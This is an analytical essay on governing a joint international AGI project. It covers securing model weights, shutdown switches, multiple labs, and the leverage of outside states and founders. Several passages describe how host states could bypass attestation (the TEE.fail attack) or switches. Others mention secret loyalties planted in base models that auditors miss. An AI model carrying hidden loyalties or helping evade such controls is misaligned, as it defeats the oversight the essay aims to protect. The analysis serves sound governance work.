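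Confidential computing tries to protect the weights while the model runs. The processor encrypts its working memory with keys that the machine's owner never sees. Before receiving any secrets, the processor produces a signed statement of which software it has loaded, a step called attestation. Each founder could release its share of the key to the weights only to machines whose attestation shows approved software.

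Confidential computing now slows the running of models only slightly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss in output on Nvidia's H100 chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a loss of 1–3% on the newer B200, and 10–13% for training. Poor configuration could raise the loss to 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and tested a single machine with eight chips, whereas training a frontier model takes thousands of machines.

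They also assumed that the security works, which is much less certain. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Nvidia leaves many technical details undefined and keeps most of the components closed, so researchers had to reconstruct how the system works before they could analyze it. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that reads a server's memory traffic with equipment costing less than $1,000. They extracted the keys that Intel's processors use for attestation, which also let them get around Nvidia's protection. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a host state would have.

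Attestation also relies on signatures that trace back to the manufacturer. The other eight founders would therefore be trusting two American companies, Intel and Nvidia, which the US government might order to vouch for a machine it had altered.

The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth among priorities for AI security, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth. Engineers still have to develop that module. Stopping the most capable states from stealing weights could take many years, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). For now, a split key would protect stored weights well but would do little against a government that controlled the building where the model was running.

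### A model that nobody holds whole

A more ambitious approach is to never put all the weights in one place. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a network divided into consecutive stages that different participants run. Each participant passes its results to the next and never sees the other stages' weights.

A patient thief could still leave, rejoin and collect the stages one at a time. To prevent this, neighboring stages regularly change their weights in ways that cancel out. If $V$ is the last matrix of one stage and $U$ the first matrix of the next, they pick a random invertible matrix $T$ and replace $V$ with $VT$ and $U$ with $T^{-1}U$. The network behaves as before, because

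$$(VT)(T^{-1}U) = VU$$

but a stage stolen on Monday no longer fits one stolen on Tuesday.

Long and colleagues tested this on two models with about half a billion and one billion weights. Ten thousand such changes left the models' output practically the same, and making a change every 30 seconds added 3% to the response time. Repairing a set of mismatched stages took at least 60% of the text needed to train the model from scratch.

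The method assumes that no participant controls more than a small fraction of the machines, but under MacAskill's plan the United States would host half of them. If the network had ten stages, with eight copies of each placed at random, the United States would have about a 96% chance of holding at least one copy of every stage at the same moment. It could then assemble the model without stitching. Founders could avoid this by reserving some stages for other countries, but any country that alone held the copies of a stage could stop the model without anyone else's agreement.

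Distance would also slow the model down. If nine stages sat in nine countries and each hop took a twentieth of a second, the model would produce about two word fragments a second in each conversation. The machines could handle many conversations at once, so this might be acceptable for overnight research but not for a surgeon's assistant. The tested model also had only a billion weights, which is tiny by frontier standards, so the results show that the idea works in principle, but its value for an AGI project remains uncertain.

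### Shutdown switches

MacAskill would give the leaders of every founding member access to switches that can shut down the project's data centers. If the United States seized the half on its territory, any other founder could turn the machines off. This works well with a split key, because cutting the power erases the decrypted weights from the chips' memory and would leave the host with idle machines and an encrypted file.

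The switch has to work in a building that the host's soldiers may control. If shutting down the machines required a signal from abroad, the soldiers could block it by cutting the cable. A safer design would make the chips stop unless they regularly received new permission signed by the founders, so that cutting the cable would shut the machines down. The host's engineers might still find a way around the permission check, and they could work on it for months before a seizure.

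If each of the nine founders independently had a 2% chance of using its switch for a bad reason in a given year, the project would have at least one wrongful shutdown in about 17% of years. Requiring two founders to act together would reduce that to about 1.3%. But a government planning a seizure would then have to win over or intimidate only seven of the other eight founders, since one founder couldn't stop it alone.

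Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept the switches. It mentions a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. The proposal doesn't specify the fractions. If they were proportional to investment, which is 52% for the United States and 15% for the eight smaller founders combined, the smaller founders could destroy about 22% of the founders' chips. If the United States broke the agreement, it would lose some computing power but could carry on with the rest.

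The project's switches cannot recall weights that have been copied. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares weights to encryption software rather than to the centrifuges that enrich uranium, because anyone can send them across the world instantly. In practice, a two-terabyte file takes under half an hour to send over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. If the United States copied the weights, it could run the model on chips owned by its cloud companies, where the project has no switches.

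A data center could limit how fast data leaves the building, since customers mostly need text. At one megabyte a second, the same file would take 23 days to copy out, giving monitors a chance to notice. This would slow down a hacker or a dishonest engineer but not police officers who carried out the disks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping weights in only a few places. Spreading working copies across many countries protects the project from the other hosts, but each new site gives thieves another target.

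### Several labs with comparable systems

Bengio proposes a network of labs in several democracies with AI of comparable strength, rather than a single system that everyone needs to guard. If one country controlled the most advanced AI and its democracy collapsed, all of humanity could be in danger. With several comparable labs, the remaining democracies could counterbalance that country.

He makes a similar argument about accidents. If the labs had been sharing their progress, a rogue AI from one lab would face several good AIs at least as capable. If that lab had been far ahead of the rest, the other AIs might not be able to match it. He also expects better research, because different teams would pursue different ideas and learn from one another.

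Bengio prefers nonprofits because investors would push the labs to keep discoveries secret and expand their market share. He wants the labs to be independent of governments because one authority over all of them would bring back the single point of failure. Public money could come with demands for military or economic advantage, so he wants the democracies to negotiate the funding together and agree to rule out such aims.

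Formal independence wouldn't stop a government from seizing a lab on its own territory, but the other labs would keep their systems. Under MacAskill's plan, a country that seized a copy of the weights could have the only frontier AI in the world if the other countries had shut down their machines.

More labs also mean more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each of five labs independently has a 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a year. The chance that at least one does is about 23%, and a thief needs only one set. But the chance that all five fail in the same year is about 3 in 10 million, which is why Bengio prefers several labs. In practice, failures would be more closely linked, because labs that share methods also make the same mistakes. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) adds that a single project would probably be harder to rob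 but would attract bigger attacks, so it's unclear which arrangement is safer from theft.

Sharing also tempts each lab to keep its best discovery secret while receiving everyone else's. A lab that did this would pull ahead, and the others might stop sharing once they suspected it. Bengio knows that national or commercial pressure could start an arms race, and he intends his ban on seeking dominance to prevent one. The umbrella organization would need inspectors inside every lab to enforce the ban. It could also schedule large training runs to start at the same time, so that no lab gained from rushing, although this would make the network look more like a single project.

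A commenter on Hadshar and Davidson's note objects that each additional AGI project adds another chance of producing a dangerous system. If each project had a 10% chance, five independent labs would have about a 41% chance of producing at least one. The commenter thinks attack is easier than defense, so safe systems wouldn't offset the harm from a dangerous one. Davidson replied that one responsible lab could help everyone by finding a way to align AI, or by producing clear evidence that ordinary training is dangerous. He guessed that this benefit outweighs the added risk at current capabilities and for the next few years, but that the balance could easily reverse once AI is superhuman.

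Bengio's case for a network depends on whether defenders with equally capable AI could stop an attacker. They might succeed in computer security, where they can repair their software before an attack. But an engineered virus could spread before anyone had made enough vaccine, however good the defenders' AI was.

### A project that only pre-trains

Hadshar and Davidson also suggest that a single project could do only pre-training (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) and safety testing, and give several private companies access to models close to its best. The companies would fine-tune these base models for particular uses and sell access to them.

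A more detailed version appeared in the online discussion of the note. The project would test for catastrophic risks and do only the further training it needed for its own research. More than five companies would build products, set prices and check the safety of particular uses. The project would have no customers, so it couldn't charge monopoly prices, steer the technology toward its own interests, or spend huge profits on lobbying. Only the project could increase the computing power for pre-training, so the companies wouldn't compete by rushing to release larger base models.

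Dividing control among several parties would deal well with an ordinary monopoly. A hospital unhappy with one company could switch to another, which an exclusive mandate would otherwise prevent. Dividing control would do much less to protect against a takeover by a small group, because the project would keep the most capable systems and could train AI research agents, which could set off an intelligence explosion. According to the proposal itself, more work is needed to show that anyone could reliably limit the project's power.

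The boundary between the stages is also hard to enforce. Developers now get much of a model's skill from training after the first stage, including practice on tasks that a computer can score, so companies with the same base model could race one another in that later training. If the project kept the weights and let companies train them only through an online service, it could cut off any company it disliked. If it handed the weights over, more than five companies would have copies that someone could steal.

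A secret loyalty planted in the base model might also survive the companies' changes and reach all their customers. Several companies with access to the weights could look for it independently, but auditors with such access have often missed hidden behaviors in experiments.

Hadshar and Davidson suggest a separate way to limit a leading project's advantage. The project would have to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best model. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If computing power quadrupled and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, competitors would be about eleven months behind. That gap could be comfortable in normal times but enormous during an intelligence explosion.

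### The funder, the host state and insiders

| Design | Largest funder | Host state | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split key | Needs other founders' keys, which allies may provide | Can probably copy weights while they run | Can't open the stored file, but may have earlier copies |
| Shutdown switches | Other founders can halt its use of the project's machines | Gets idle machines, unless it has copied the weights or bypassed the switch | Founders can stop them once they find out |
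| Several labs | Would have to win influence over each lab | Can seize only the labs on its territory | Control one lab, which the others can check and oppose |
| Pre-training only | Loses control of sales but may still control the best models | Can seize the base models and any companies on its territory | Can plant a secret loyalty that reaches every company |

Bengio's network protects best against a government that is both the largest funder and a host, as the United States would be in MacAskill's plan. A copy of one lab's weights wouldn't make that government the only power with frontier AI. But slowing down would be harder without a single controlled project, and nine governments that wanted a monopoly for safety reasons might not accept that.

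If the founders kept a single project, they could still combine the other designs. A split key and strict limits on outgoing data would make it hard for a few engineers to steal the weights. Switches would let the other founders stop the project's machines, and leaving sales to companies would reduce the project's power over its customers. A host state with its own chips and a copy of the weights could still escape all these controls. The founders could reduce that risk by keeping the strongest models out of the largest funder's data centers and using those sites for weaker models whose theft would matter less.

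The United States might refuse to pay for AGI that it couldn't run at home, so its allies would need to reach an agreement with it before the first large training run, while they still had leverage. Before then, the founders could also let each country's engineers try to bypass the switches and copy a harmless test model, and prohibit larger runs until those attempts had failed.

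## Dependence of states outside the project

The founders could divide control among themselves and still leave more than 180 countries with none. Those countries might get AI on generous terms, but they would have little recourse if the project changed the terms.

### Needing a supplier and having a master

Fiji imports all its oil, so it depends on foreign suppliers. But no single supplier can tell Fiji what to do, because another would sell to it instead. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) distinguishes this kind of dependence from domination, which he defines as being open to interference at will. Interfering means removing an option, making it worse, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do so. In his example, an employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions lets her speak freely at election time, but she still speaks only with the employer's permission.

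Suppose the project gives Fiji's hospitals and tax office its best models almost free, but no treaty entitles Fiji to them and the project's board can vote to end the service. Fiji's ministers would consider that before criticizing the project at the UN. If a treaty guaranteed the service for twenty years and a tribunal could enforce it, Fiji would need the project just as much but would have less reason to defer to it. The project could still coerce a country that used no AI if it were able to disable that country's power grid.

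A company that refuses to sell something doesn't normally dominate anyone, but a project with an exclusive mandate could, because it could refuse to sell access to its AGI and also forbid everyone else to build their own.

Some philosophers object that non-domination is just an obscure name for being reasonably sure that nobody will interfere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives Pettit's answer that a reliably kind master is still a master, and that the remedy is to reduce his power rather than improve his character. Outside states would want limits on the project's power on either view, because they couldn't be very sure that a project whose leaders and member governments kept changing would leave them alone.

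The philosopher Niko Kolodny prefers to talk about subordination, meaning ranking below someone in a social hierarchy. He thinks only individual people can be subordinate or superior in this sense, so a country couldn't be subordinate to a project. Pettit also ultimately cares about individuals, but he allows that a collective body can dominate them, so his account better fits a project with a governing board.

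Many states outside the project would be authoritarian, and Pettit has held that only states that represent their people can object to domination by other states. *The Domination of States* (2016) disputes this, arguing that whoever dominates a state also dominates its people, at least in their power to decide how they are governed. People living under a dictator would gain nothing from being dominated by a foreign power as well.

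### What "good standing" offers

To be "in good standing" under MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought, a non-member must verifiably not have tried to train a model above $10^{27}$ FLOP without permission, and must not have committed cyberattacks or other aggression against members. In return, it may buy online access to any models the project makes available, trade in AI-developed products, and receive part of the profits. Members also promise it a "fair share of newly-valuable resources" and promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty.

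Members would cut off all AI-related trade with countries that aren't in good standing. The draft guarantees the right to buy frontier chips only to members, so even an outside country that followed every rule might be unable to run strong models on its own machines and would have to use the project's.

The members decide by a two-thirds vote which countries are in good standing. The draft doesn't specify what happens when a vote falls short. If countries keep their standing until two thirds vote to remove it, the United States could protect any country it liked with its 52% of the votes. If countries first have to win two thirds, it could deny standing to any country it disliked. Either way, outsiders would have reason to stay on good terms with the United States. The project can also change the training cap, and non-members have no vote on that.

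### India's share and Fiji's

If $n$ countries in good standing share the reserved 10% of the equity and have $P$ people between them, a country with $P_i$ people gets

$$s_i = \frac{5\%}{n} + 5\% \times \frac{P_i}{P}$$

Suppose all 184 UN members other than the nine founders qualify. Together they have about 7.5 billion people, including nearly 1.5 billion in India and 930,000 in Fiji. The last two columns assume that the project makes a profit of $1 trillion a year and pays all of it out.

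| Country | Equal part | Population part | Total | Yearly income | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.027% | 0.98% | 1.01% | $10 billion | $7 |
| Fiji | 0.027% | 0.0006% | 0.028% | $280 million | $300 |

Fiji would do well, since $280 million is nearly 5% of its economy. India's share would be about 0.25% of India's economy, and India has more to lose because its software and IT services companies export more than $200 billion a year, much of it work that an AGI could do. The project's profits would have to reach about $20 trillion a year before India's share matched those exports.

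The formula also gives states outside the project a reason not to defend one another. If China lost its good standing, its part of the reserve would go to the other outside states, and India's share would rise to about 1.2%.

Neither country would be likely to get a seat on the board, since seats are for countries with more than 1% of the *investment*. The reserved shares look like a gift, so they probably wouldn't count as investment. Even if they did, India would have only 1.01%, which would fall to 0.92% if the founders also drew on the reserve.

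India could join and buy enough equity for a board seat. A 1% stake in a $1 trillion training run would cost $10 billion, about eight times the five-year budget of India's national AI program. The same stake would cost Fiji more than its annual output. Small states might do better by pooling their money, because the draft lets "economic areas" buy equity. Africa's 54 countries would together hold about 2.5% from the reserve alone, though the draft would have to let groups of countries sit on the board. The holder of a seat with so few votes would have little influence on decisions but would see the board's papers.

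### Promises made before a power shift

The political scientist James Fearon explains why such promises may not hold in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He imagines two states that divide something valuable every year, one of which is about to become much stronger. The rising state can promise to keep taking only its present share, but once it is stronger it will be able to demand more, and no higher authority can hold it to the promise. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight now, while it still has a good chance, even if neither state lies or changes its intentions. It fears "the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

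In the model, as long as the rising state would later stop short of demanding everything, the declining state does better by fighting now if

$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c\,(1-\delta)^2$$

where $p_1$ is the rising state's chance of winning a war today, $p_2$ its chance after the shift, $c$ what a war would cost the declining state, and $\delta$ how much a state values next year relative to this one. The thing they divide is worth 1 a year.

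If $\delta = 0.9$, this year's prize is worth 1 and all present and future years together are worth 10. If the rising state's chance of winning goes from 50% to 55%, the left side is slightly negative, so the declining state should never attack. If the chance jumps to 95%, the rising state could later demand everything from a rival that expected a war to cost it more than 0.5. A declining state that gave in would then get at most 1. If it fought now, it could expect 5 minus the cost of the war, so attacking is better unless the war would cost more than 4, or 40% of everything at stake. Real leaders are more cautious than this, and Fearon doubts that such reasoning has often started a war without other causes.

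AGI could produce the larger kind of shift. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses Fearon's argument to claim that war is a significant risk in the period before one state builds superintelligence. In its note on world government, Forethought says frightened outsiders might steal the model weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb data centers. It therefore wants outsiders to get major benefits and credible reassurances. China could carry out threats like these, but Fiji couldn't, so it would have to accept whatever the project gave it.

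Accepting the training cap could weaken an outsider. Fearon describes how Finland refused in 1939 to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it thought Stalin would use them to demand more. Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism in other disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, and in wars that states start to stop a rival's rise. The cap would hardly affect India today. By late 2025 its government had gathered about 38,000 AI chips for shared use, and even if all were as fast as Nvidia's H100, a run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would take them two years. But India would give up the option of building a rival system, an option that might otherwise lead the project to keep treating it well.

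### Making the promise credible

Fearon notes that a rising state can make itself safer by handing over some of the sources of its new strength. European powers that gained territory used to do something similar when they let their rivals take "compensation". Before it built AGI, the project could give outsiders chips, data centers and the weights of slightly older models. It could later refuse them new models, but it couldn't switch off the old ones. But every extra copy of the weights gives thieves and reckless governments another chance to misuse them.

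In economics, a hostage is something valuable that a party loses if it breaks its word. The project could deposit $50 billion with a neutral bank, which would pay the money to outsiders if a tribunal found a breach. This would deter small breaches, such as overcharging for access, but not one from which the project expected to gain trillions. A data center in India would be a better hostage while the project needed it, but the project would need it less as it built more data centers elsewhere.

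A right to join would let outside states become members if they disliked how the project treated them. MacAskill would invite every country to join, but members with two thirds of the votes could turn away a country that is willing to pay and obey the rules. The charter could instead set a price for joining and a number of years during which nobody could refuse an applicant. The founders would then have to admit governments they distrusted, though a new member with 1% of the votes couldn't do much harm by voting and might do more by spying.

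The founders could also train the promise of sovereignty into the AI systems and give outside states one of the digital keys needed to amend it. India and Brazil, for example, could then block a change that all nine founders wanted. This is the only one of these devices that might still work once the project became stronger than everyone else, but outsiders would need to send inspectors to check that the training had worked and that no unrestricted version existed.

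Fearon adds that bargaining over a source of power leads to war only when even the smallest possible transfer abruptly changes the odds of winning. This is a reason for outsiders to make concessions in steps. They could accept a limit on training for one year at a time, and renew it only after the promised chips and older models had arrived.

### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest precedent. Most of its members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. Article VI commits all parties to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith.

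The nuclear powers point out that Article VI contains no deadline and that arsenals have shrunk since the Cold War. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. By January 2025 it had 12,241, according to a count by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Most of the reduction came from agreements between Washington and Moscow, so it is weak evidence that countries without the weapons can make the nuclear powers keep their commitments.

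On the other side, an opinion article in InDepthNews argues that the duty is to achieve disarmament as well as discuss it, as the International Court of Justice advised in 1996, and that the nuclear powers gave an "unequivocal undertaking" in 2000 to eliminate their arsenals. The Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* finds that none of the five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to be complying, and that the United States and Russia now have no agreed limits on their arsenals for the first time since 1972.

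In May 2026 the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed text for the third time in a row. Geo News reported that negotiators had already dropped a direct call for new arms talks between the United States and Russia. According to Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash*, the United States accused Iran of violating the treaty and of keeping inspectors out of sites bombed in 2025. Iran blamed the United States for the conference's failure.

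*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) argues that each of the last three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, most recently Iran. If so, the failures are weak evidence about whether the treaty's bargain as a whole works. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the Iran war, but partly faults the nuclear powers for their reluctance to talk seriously about disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that members still broadly support the treaty. They have good reason to, since it gives each some assurance that its neighbors aren't building a bomb.

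The nuclear powers have been more reliable in stopping the spread of weapons, where the Non-Proliferation Treaty suited them, than in keeping their promise to disarm, which would end their advantage. This is roughly what one would expect from Fearon's argument. The treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 had also left the other members with little to bargain with.

Ukraine's experience is a harsher warning about promises to respect a state's sovereignty. In 1994 it agreed to give up the nuclear warheads it had inherited from the Soviet Union, while Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom promised to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise twenty years later by seizing Crimea. Ukraine had never had full control of the warheads, though, so it may have given up less than it seems.

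Whether a country is in good standing can depend on politics, as India's case shows. India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and foreign suppliers cut off most nuclear trade with it after it tested a device in 1974. In 2008 they exempted it from their rules at the United States' urging, although it had built a nuclear arsenal and still hadn't signed. A large country that the United States wants as a partner can negotiate to regain access, but a small one like Fiji probably couldn't.

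A state outside an AGI project would have less leverage from threatening to leave its agreement than a non-nuclear state has under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country can leave that treaty on three months' notice, and an advanced industrial one could build a bomb within a few years. A country that gave up frontier AI would fall further behind every year it complied, so its threat to leave would steadily weaken.

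### Access in 2026

Governments and companies already restrict AI sales by country. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that let 18 allies buy advanced chips fairly freely, capped sales to most other countries, including India, and continued to bar sales to China. The eight countries that MacAskill proposes as founders alongside the United States were all among the 18. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to sell to companies that are more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they operate.

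This year's restrictions reached much further. American export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 left foreign customers waiting for a decision their governments had no say in. OpenAI's tiers for GPT-5.6 and November's tighter chip rules followed.

Middle powers and developing countries have mostly responded by asking for a say in AI governance and cheaper access to the technology. In July 2025 the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India and China, called for the UN to lead on AI governance and for developing countries to have more access to AI. China proposed a world AI cooperation organization the same month. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue among governments. India made wider access to computing power a theme of the summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, and more than 30 political leaders have since backed the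 call for an international AI agency. Bengio goes further in principle, arguing that the world should manage transformative AI as a global public good. These proposals would give outsiders more information and perhaps more computing power, but not a right to frontier models that they could enforce against the supplier.

### The reply that outsiders have nothing to lose

MacAskill responds to complaints about his terms by arguing that most countries are on course to have no control over AGI anyway. If the United States built it alone, he writes, others would be "comparatively shut out" of the control and the benefits. Fiji owns no part of OpenAI or Anthropic, and neither company has promised to respect its sovereignty. Under his draft, Fiji would get shares and such a promise, and would give up nothing in return because it was never going to train a frontier model.

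This reply is strong on money but weaker on domination, because outsiders today can choose among several American companies or download Chinese open-weight models. Those models trail the best closed ones by months, and nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Under an exclusive mandate, models outside the project would stop improving at the cap while the project's own kept improving, until the alternatives were of little use.

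The founders could preserve some of that choice by publishing the weights of each model two years after its release, unless testers found it too dangerous. Under MacAskill's draft, every such release would need two thirds of the votes, so the United States could block it. If publication were the default and a two-thirds vote were needed to stop it, outsiders could count on it without asking each time.

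## Whether a joint project concentrates power more than a race won by one country

In his reply to outside states, MacAskill compares a joint project with the United States building AGI alone. But without a joint project, companies might instead keep developing AI under government regulation. Several projects might reach AGI at about the same time and stay close, or one might get too far ahead to catch. These possibilities overlap, because a race between regulated companies could end with several strong rivals or with one winner, which a government might then take over.

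A joint project could concentrate power less than some of these alternatives and more than others. Even if it is safer than a national project, it could be more dangerous than five competing companies.

### MacAskill's comparison

In his proposal for Forethought, MacAskill compares a joint project with three alternatives.

| Alternative | For the joint project | Against the joint project |
|---|---|---|
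| US government project | Limits any one country's power, is more legitimate, makes formal sharing of benefits more likely, and may have a longer lead | More bureaucracy, and more parties who could leak secrets |
| Regulated companies | A monopoly is more likely, which could reduce racing and leave more time for safety, and security may be better | Could concentrate power, invite abuse and reduce innovation |
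| UN-led project | More feasible, with fewer concessions to authoritarian countries and less risk of deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimate, and less likely to include China |

Concern about concentration of power therefore favors a joint project over an American one, but regulated companies over a joint project. MacAskill tentatively thinks a joint project is the best feasible option, though he says in a footnote that he has grown more hesitant since first writing the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that a software-driven intelligence explosion would be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment. Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly because they make competitive development look safer.

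In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill described the joint project mainly as safer than an American one, not necessarily as ideal. He called himself "very pro distribution of power". Some people who worry about human extinction would prefer a single powerful actor to guide the world through the dangerous period. MacAskill thinks any single actor probably has mistaken moral views, and that the people who reach supreme power are often much worse than average.

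### The case against a single project

Hadshar and Davidson compared one project with several in *Should there be just one western AGI project*, published in December 2024 and updated in March 2025. They considered merging the Western projects or shutting down all but the leader, and by "Western" they mostly meant American. Hadshar later wrote the note on world government with MacAskill. They preferred several governments to one, so that note doesn't contradict the earlier one.

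Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to concentrate power in several ways. It would have more resources than any one of its former competitors, and fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose its abuses. Everyone else would probably get worse AI, since a monopoly has less need to sell its best models. The project would also become more entangled with the US government, because a president with limited time could follow one project more closely than five companies.

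Founders could try to replace competition with rules. They could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, require the project to disclose what its systems can do, and forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in media companies. Hadshar and Davidson think such rules would be less robust than competition because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A project with enormous power might ignore them, and Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that came close to solving this problem.

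Their best guess was that a single project would be "probably net bad", but they were very unsure. They thought China might respond by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the model weights, which would cancel much of the benefit of ending the race among American companies. They also said they could be wrong if regulation failed to make those companies more careful, if several projects proved impossible to secure, or if somebody designed a single project with strong checks. The danger of losing control of AI might also outweigh the danger of concentrated power. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they said was lower than many people's estimates.

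One reader objected that the analysis had missed the main benefit of a single project, which was that its bureaucracy would slow AI down a lot. The reply was that this was a reasonable view, but that a slowdown was not desirable if it also made the project less competent.

### Applying the case to a joint project

The loss of rivals would be worse under an exclusive mandate than under the single American project that Hadshar and Davidson studied, which would still have Chinese competitors. If China accepted the joint project's cap on training, no one outside the project would have comparable systems.

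A joint project should depend less on one government than a national project would. But Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that MacAskill's plan would let the United States "call the shots day to day". For ordinary decisions, the joint project would then depend on the US government about as much as a US national project would. The other governments would at least have board members who might notice an abuse.

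Competition also depends on policy, so the contrast between the two is less sharp than it seems. A government can merge companies, seize one, or use export controls to favor another. Some rules are also harder to drop than others. A president might relax the rules of an American project by executive order, whereas changing a treaty would need other governments' votes. The president could still break the treaty, but only over their objections.

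Competition does have an advantage, because it works without anyone deciding to enforce it. A company has to keep improving and selling its products even if its managers would prefer not to. But this pressure mostly encourages wider access. It doesn't stop a company from helping its government spy on political opponents, and may encourage the company to do so if the government is a good customer.

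In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar said she still worried about international bodies that put all AI development in one institution, but that she and MacAskill were more enthusiastic about one that hired several competing developers. MacAskill's draft lets the project hire more than one company. Each contractor could then look for secret loyalties in the others' models, and an engineer who saw something wrong could move to a competitor. But the project would own all the models and pay all the contractors, who might therefore be reluctant to expose its managers.

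### Would the members restrain one another?

MacAskill gives two reasons why a coalition of democracies is less likely than a single democracy to become authoritarian. First, every member fears that another will take away its power, so the members will probably demand checks. Second, few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want to be one than a leader picked at random.

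MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) offer a simple model in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*. Suppose any one democratic leader has a 20% chance of trying to make the project autocratic. If $n$ countries would have to cooperate to do this, and their leaders decide independently, the chance that they all try is $0.2^n$, which is 4% for two countries and 0.16% for four.

Leaders don't decide independently, since a war or an economic crisis can push several democracies in the same direction. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an authoritarian wave that raises each leader's chance of wanting autocracy to 70%, and that this chance is otherwise about 14%, which keeps the average at 20%. All four leaders would then want autocracy about 2.4% of the time. This is about fifteen times the original estimate, but still far below the 20% chance for a single leader.

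One reader of the note raised the related objection that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their political opponents at home, so the coalition might come to behave like one country with one electorate. The same political movement could then win in several member states at once. The reader wanted institutions that could survive many simultaneous failures.

MacAskill's voting rules are a bigger problem for the model than correlated politics. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone, so $n$ is 1 and the chance is 20%, the same as in a national project. The argument about the median leader fails for the same reason, because the American president would decide regardless of what the other eight leaders wanted. If each of the nine founders had one vote, five would have to agree, and the chance would fall to about 2% if the leaders were independent. For major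 decisions, requiring six founders to agree would reduce it to about 0.2%, provided that the treaty included this requirement and the United States kept its veto.

Even good voting rules wouldn't help if a president seized the data centers. Another reader doubted that officials would use AGI for the public at all, since no government has had a chance to gain so much power so quickly. In this reader's view, a few people in government might use it for themselves, as a company's leaders might.

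Over several terms of office, however, a coalition is safer, because a national project would be at risk if any one president wanted autocracy. If each of five successive presidents independently had a 20% chance of wanting it, the chance that at least one would is 67%. If a coalition had four leaders with the same independent odds each term, and all four had to want autocracy at once, the chance over five terms would be about 0.8%.

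### Counting the people represented

In Forethought's argument from numbers, MacAskill and Hadshar compare by orders of magnitude how many people are represented: one ruler, a hundred million people, or all eight billion. They count this way because they care about moral diversity and think that if more views are represented, at least some decision-makers will be thoughtful.

This is a good argument against dictatorship, but it gives little reason to prefer a joint project to a democratic national one. The United States has about 340 million people, and the nine founders have about 760 million. Going from an American project under working democratic control to the coalition would therefore add only about a third of an order of magnitude, while going from the coalition to the whole world would add about three times as much. On this measure, nearly all the benefit of the coalition comes from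 making an American dictatorship less likely.

Forethought puts approval of rule by a strong leader or the military at 64% across 24 countries and 31% in the likely members. These figures appear to come from a 2023 survey described in Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024). Pew reports that support ranged from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India, with a median of 31% across all 24 countries.

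Forethought probably got 64% by weighting countries by population. India has about two fifths of the people in the 24 countries, and without it the weighted figure would be a little under half. Population weights make sense if everyone in the world has an equal vote. If every country had an equal vote, the median country would be a better guide, and support there was no higher than Forethought's figure for the likely members.

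The survey also doesn't suggest that the United States would be an especially safe sole owner. The Independent reports figures of 32% for the United States and 37% for Britain. Pew Research Center's *Attitudes toward different types of government systems* reports that support for a strong leader unchecked by parliament or the courts had risen since 2017 in eight of 22 countries and fallen in four.

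When Pew asked people how to make democracy work better in their own country, hardly anyone proposed replacing it. The share reached 1% only in Greece, Israel and Spain. But the question was about their own country, and what people tell a pollster is weak evidence of how their leaders would treat an AGI project.

### A break-even formula

Concentrated power doesn't always lead to disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentrated power must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail. A comparison between a joint project and a race won by one country should therefore use the chance of unchecked abuse, in which a small group uses AI to dominate others and nobody stops it.

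Suppose $d$ is the chance that a race ends with one dominant country or project under its control. Let $a_J$, $a_N$ and $a_M$ be the chances of unchecked abuse under a joint project, a national winner and several rivals. A joint project carries less risk than a race if

$$a_J < d \times a_N + (1-d) \times a_M$$

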